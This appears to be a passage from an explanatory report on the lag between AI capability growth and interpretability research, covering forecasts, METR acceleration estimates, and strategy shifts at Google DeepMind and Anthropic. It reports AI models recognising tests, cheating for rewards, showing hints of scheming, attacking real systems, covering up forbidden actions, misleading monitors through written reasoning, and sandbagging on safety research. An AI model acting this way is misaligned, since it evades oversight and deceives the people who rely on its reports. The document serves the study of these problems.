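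Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He was also optimistic about interpretability, because researchers had learned in the previous year to trace a model's reasoning and identify millions of concepts inside it. He would "bet strongly" that it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. If the powerful systems arrived in 2027 and reliable inspection in 2030, people would depend on the systems for three years without being able to inspect them properly. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

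He proposed ways to speed up interpretability research and give it more time to catch up with capability. He asked companies and universities to put more people on interpretability, and governments to make companies disclose how they use it in safety tests. He opposed a legal duty to inspect models' internals, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify. He also wanted export controls on chips to China, so that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Anthropic stood to gain from some of these measures, because it competes with Chinese developers and hoped to use interpretability to win customers.

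People can accept that models are opaque and still reject the conclusion. They may think other safeguards make up for the lack of understanding, or they may expect either understanding or capability to advance at a different speed.

### The target for 2027

Amodei also set a goal for Anthropic that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That is three years before the earliest date in his own bet, so the goal is better read as an ambition than a forecast. He compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scan that would detect tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and a model's general strengths and weaknesses. This requires much less than complete reverse engineering, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without fully understanding how the body works.

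Anthropic does not appear to have published a measure of its progress towards the target. Such a measure would be hard to devise, because nobody can tell when a method has found most of a model's problems without knowing how many there are.

Another of the company's goals was easier to judge because it included a clear comparison. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to building an internal system for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who are rewarded for finding such jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it had run since April.

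Planted flaws could provide a similar comparison for interpretability. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic could report a detection rate over many such exercises, although planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones.

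The 2026 results suggest the target is still some way off. Anthropic's tools revealed test awareness in models before their release, the sort of problem Amodei had in mind. But when the company investigated why Claude had attacked real systems, the readouts were inconclusive, and it placed more trust in what Claude had written.

### How fast capability is growing

METR has estimated, from inside Anthropic, how fast AI capabilities are advancing. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems). METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. METR saw no bottleneck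 that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

The estimate relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration is clear only when the index includes Anthropic's unreleased internal models. Adding the latest of these raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Outsiders therefore have to take the acceleration largely on trust, as they do Anthropic's findings about Claude's internals.

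The result surprised METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. It also covers only Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the index in late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, but equal scores on one date do not show that OpenAI had sped up by the same amount.

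In lectures that November, Paul Christiano predicted that AI would improve much faster within a year or two as it automates AI research (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Christiano helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he was speaking for himself. His forecast adds no new measurement, but it is consistent with the timing that worried Amodei.

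### How old the models were

The simplest way to measure the lag is to count the months between a model's release and the main study of its internals.

| Model | Released | Study published | Delay | What the study explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2024 | 15 months | One layer, with a reconstruction that cut performance to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute |
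| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | May 2024 | 2 months | One layer, with features for about 60% of London boroughs |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | June 2025 | 13 months | Ten features that affect one kind of misbehaviour |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Part of the mechanism, on about a quarter of the prompts tried |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | End of September 2025 | Start of April 2026 | 6 months | Directions for 171 emotion words and their effect on some behaviours |
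| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | With the model | None | Signs of test awareness and rule-breaking |

The last row shows progress in one respect, because Anthropic had moved interpretability into its pre-release tests, early enough for the results to influence the release decision. But the questions had become narrower. OpenAI's researchers tried to list everything represented in one layer of GPT-4, whereas Anthropic's asked whether Mythos Preview detected when it was being tested and when it was breaking rules. Researchers can answer narrow questions like these before release without understanding the model any better than its predecessors.

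The delays also vary by company. OpenAI's two studies each appeared more than a year after the model's release, and Anthropic's appeared within six months. OpenAI published its GPT-4 results a month after it released GPT-4o. Even Anthropic's delays are long for the industry. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a rival may have caught up with a model before its developer publishes an account of how it works. The table also excludes any time staff may have spent using a model internally before its release.

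When capabilities advance faster, the same delay leaves understanding further behind. If they advance at twice the earlier rate, the six months between the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the study of its emotion vectors contain as much progress as a year did before. Given METR's confidence interval, those six months could be equivalent to anywhere from about 8 to 18 months at the earlier rate.

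The share of a model that researchers have explained is even harder to estimate. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had about 12 million live features, or 1.2% of a billion. But the billion is a guess, and a feature doesn't necessarily correspond to exactly one concept.

### Why the two sides have no common unit

Capability and understanding are measured on different scales. Epoch's index is in points. METR's time horizon is in hours, the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. The results in the table are shares of boroughs, prompts or training compute, so a result such as 60% of London boroughs can't be subtracted from an index score. The results can't be compared with each other either. A study that explained a quarter of the prompts it tried can't be said to have explained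 more or less of its model than one that found ten features for one behaviour.

Capability is also easier to score than understanding. Researchers can test a program or check a mathematical proof, but they have no known correct answers for what a feature means. They have learned to distrust the scores they use instead, because partly random dictionaries score almost as well as trained ones.

Amodei avoids the problem by comparing dates. He asks whether reliable inspection will exist by the time models reach a dangerous level of capability. This comparison needs no common unit, but it requires judging which level is dangerous and how reliable the inspection must be. Someone who sets a high threshold for danger and a low one for reliability can accept all the measurements above and still deny that there is a worrying lag.

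Understanding can also grow while the lag widens. Suppose researchers can explain 100 of a model's 1,000 important mechanisms, and two years later they can explain 300 of the newest model's 6,000. The number they can explain has tripled, but the share has fallen from 10% to 5%.

### Google DeepMind turns to practical problems

Both leading teams have changed their plans, which is evidence of how people with full access to production models judge the prospects. Google DeepMind's team announced its change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It said that over the previous year it had moved from complete reverse engineering towards whatever would most help artificial general intelligence (AGI) turn out well. AGI here means AI about as capable as people across most tasks.

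One reason was that the researchers were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including their own, and saw obstacles that they did not expect to overcome soon. Dictionaries of features leave an error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers remove a component of a network, other components may take over its function, so the experiment understates the component's importance. A chatbot that works as an agent also goes through many rounds of writing, using tools and reading the results, so an account of one run of the network explains little of what the chatbot does. Networks designed to be readable avoid some of these problems, but the team saw no sign that they would become cheap enough for the most capable models.

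The other reason was that recent models recognise when they are being tested, cheat for rewards and show hints of scheming, so researchers can now study these problems directly instead of preparing for them with simpler models.

The team now begins with a practical goal and chooses a "proxy task", a test on today's models that gives objective evidence of progress towards that goal. Examples include discovering a goal that someone has hidden in a model and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The researchers try the simplest methods first, including reading the chain of thought, and develop new ones only if those fail. They still explore out of curiosity, but aim to limit this to two weeks before looking for a task that could test whether the insight is real.

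Google DeepMind's team concluded that researchers can do valuable work with a very incomplete understanding of a model. Their main example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misalignment on the company's existing tests, which seemed too good to be true. When Lindsey's team steered the model away from recognising that it was in a test, the rate rose to about 8%. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it. The experiment showed that the 0% could not be trusted. It is weaker evidence that the true rate was 8%, because steering may have changed something besides test awareness, as Google DeepMind's team acknowledges.

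The team kept using probes, steering and close investigation of puzzling behaviour, and it kept sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody had thought to look for. It criticised itself for spending much of 2024 improving the autoencoders' trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, which taught it little about whether the features were useful. It called reverse-engineering networks "one bet among several" and did not ask others to stop, but it wanted them to judge that work by its results on tasks too.

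Nanda, who leads the team, said more bluntly in an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability.

### Anthropic follows a year later

On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards research that it expects to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

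Lindsey's reasons concern the demand for interpretability more than disappointment with it. Written reasoning is becoming less useful to monitors, and Claude and other systems have attacked real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When this happens, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking", which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability. By December, Anthropic had published a separate assessment of the UK AI Security Institute incident, which its September report had left out. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect the alignment of future models.

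Anthropic still does some basic science, including research on how models think and generalise, but it now studies models at several levels of abstraction. Its publications had already been changing. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the team's papers, lists a December 2025 project that trained language models to answer questions about their own activations, followed by the emotion study in April 2026. Neither is an attempt to break a whole model into parts. Work on the older programme continued, however. The feed also lists a tool for visualising attention heads, released in May, and in June Der, Kamath and Thompson, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, presented a new variant of the sparse autoencoder in the team's *Circuits Updates*.

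### What the changes are evidence for

Google DeepMind's decision is good evidence that complete reverse engineering was going slowly. Its researchers had worked on it for years, had full access to Google's models and had good reason to want it to succeed. Anthropic's decision is weaker evidence, because a team whose company has just had several security incidents would move people to investigations even if its long-term research were going well.

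The two decisions are also not fully independent. The teams read each other's work, and Google DeepMind's best example of the practical approach was a project led by Lindsey.

Both decisions suggest that the researchers think time is short. A project with an even chance of succeeding within eight years, but almost no chance within two, would be excellent if dangerous systems were 20 years away and poor if they were two years away. Google DeepMind's team thought AGI was likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it favoured research that could produce useful results in that time. It added that tests with quick feedback would be worthwhile even if AGI were 20 years away.

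Readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* disagreed about whether this was wise. One argued that asking how research will pay off steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, so people who think such steps can substantially reduce the risk should generally prefer them. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and criticised the field for letting one approach dominate for years.

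*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge methods that inspect a model's internals by the same practical score as methods that only read its text, they will keep only the work that beats the text-only methods, whether or not it produced any understanding. Methods that inspect internals also take more resources. The post gives natural-language autoencoders as an example of a method that could end up failing on both practical performance and understanding, since they can invent the thoughts they are supposed to reveal.

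The objection has some force against scores such as a probe's accuracy, which can rise without anyone learning why the probe works. It is weaker against tasks that require an explanation. A researcher who correctly predicts which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour has learned something about its cause. Prediction is also the strictest of the three grades of evidence. But deadlines may push researchers towards easier tasks that don't require an explanation.

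### Managing without full understanding

The lag matters less if partial understanding is enough. According to a course outline from MAIA, an AI safety group at MIT, Nanda thinks interpretability will never reliably catch a deceptive AI and should be one part of a layered defence rather than its centre.

A weak tool can still help if it catches what another tool misses. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 30% of serious misconduct and a probe misses 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 12%. If the probe catches nothing that the text monitor missed, the combined figure stays at 30%. A probe is therefore most valuable if it works where written reasoning misleads a monitor, as Mythos 5's written reasoning would have.

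Anthropic already argues for the safety of its models in this layered way. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The claim is based on several kinds of evidence, including experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how the company trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment. A fault in one would not undermine the whole case. But some faults could affect more than one, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that test awareness may be more common than it believes.

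Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, argues that people can use and regulate AI systems without fully understanding them. Amodei concedes part of this in a footnote, where he lists economies and human brain development among the things that people understand in principle, and sometimes control, without understanding in detail. The rules he proposed in November 2026 also do not depend on full understanding. According to Mathur, he called for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, and regulators with the power to block a model's release or even its training.

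Kapoor's objection is strongest where harm is visible and people can correct it, as when a chatbot gives a customer bad information. Regulators can then judge the system by its results. The objection is weaker for a system that behaves well because it recognises a test, since the results regulators see are then a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere. Good results are also not enough under some existing laws. Amodei points to mortgage decisions, which lenders in some places must be able to explain. Kapoor therefore gives good reasons not to make full understanding a general condition for using AI, but these reasons don't justify using the most capable systems without inspecting them.

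Developers can also narrow the gap by slowing down. In 2025 Amodei called the technology's progress inexorable and hoped only to steer it. Mathur reports that in November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. The six-week delay is short compared with a lag that Amodei measured in years. Before using a significant new algorithm in training, Anthropic now also assesses whether it would make models harder to monitor. This measure could matter more than the delay because it could prevent some of the lag from arising.

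### Whether AI agents can close the gap

The most hopeful reply is that AI agents will speed up interpretability as they have sped up capability research. This would have to happen unevenly to change the order in which the two arrive. Let *T* be the time until dangerous systems exist and *U* the time until reliable inspection, both at the original pace. If agents make capability research *a* times faster and interpretability *b* times faster, inspection arrives first only if:

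*U* / *b* < *T* / *a*, or equivalently *b* / *a* > *U* / *T*

On Amodei's 2025 figures, dangerous systems were about two years away and the means to inspect them five to ten. For inspection to be ready in time, AI agents would have to speed up interpretability 2.5 to 5 times as much as they speed up capability research. If they already double the pace of capability research, as METR estimates, they would have to make interpretability research 5 to 10 times faster. If they only doubled the pace of both, inspection would take 2.5 to 5 years, but the dangerous systems would arrive after one.

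Such an uneven gain is conceivable because people still do much of the slow work, such as reading attribution graphs, and language models already do some of it, such as labelling features. Google DeepMind's team considers it real progress that some investigations are now systematic enough for agents to carry out.

The published results also show where automation fails. Automatic labels can be wrong even when they score well, and people still have to group features by hand. METR's investigators rated the judgement of the agents they used on the Hugging Face attack well below that of human researchers.

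Small errors also accumulate. If an agent labels each feature correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, an explanation with ten labelled steps has about a 60% chance of being entirely correct, and one with thirty steps has about a 21% chance. An agent that works a hundred times faster than a person would therefore produce many explanations with at least one mistake, and someone would still have to find the mistakes.

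Agents do best where they can check their own work. In August 2026 Anthropic described a system that searches the literature for ways to correct a fault in a model's behaviour, proposes a training method, tries it, and keeps what works. It improved benchmark scores for all ten kinds of misbehaviour tested without reducing the models' general ability, according to Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert*. The magazine cautions that success on ten benchmarks does not show that the models would behave well outside them. The system did not explain any model's internals. It could discard failed methods because each benchmark gave it a score, but interpretability has few scores that researchers trust. An agent told to maximise the usual measure of how interpretable features are might find more features that score well but are misleading.

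Planting flaws in models could allow better scoring, because the people who planted the flaws know the answers. An agent could practise on thousands of these altered models and learn which methods find the flaws. Researchers would then have to test whether its skill carries over to flaws that nobody planted.

They would also have to trust the agent. Anthropic's August report treats sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can, as one way the company's own systems could cause serious harm while its staff use them. A model that sandbags on safety research could report that it found nothing. The report also includes Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment, which covers Claude and other systems.
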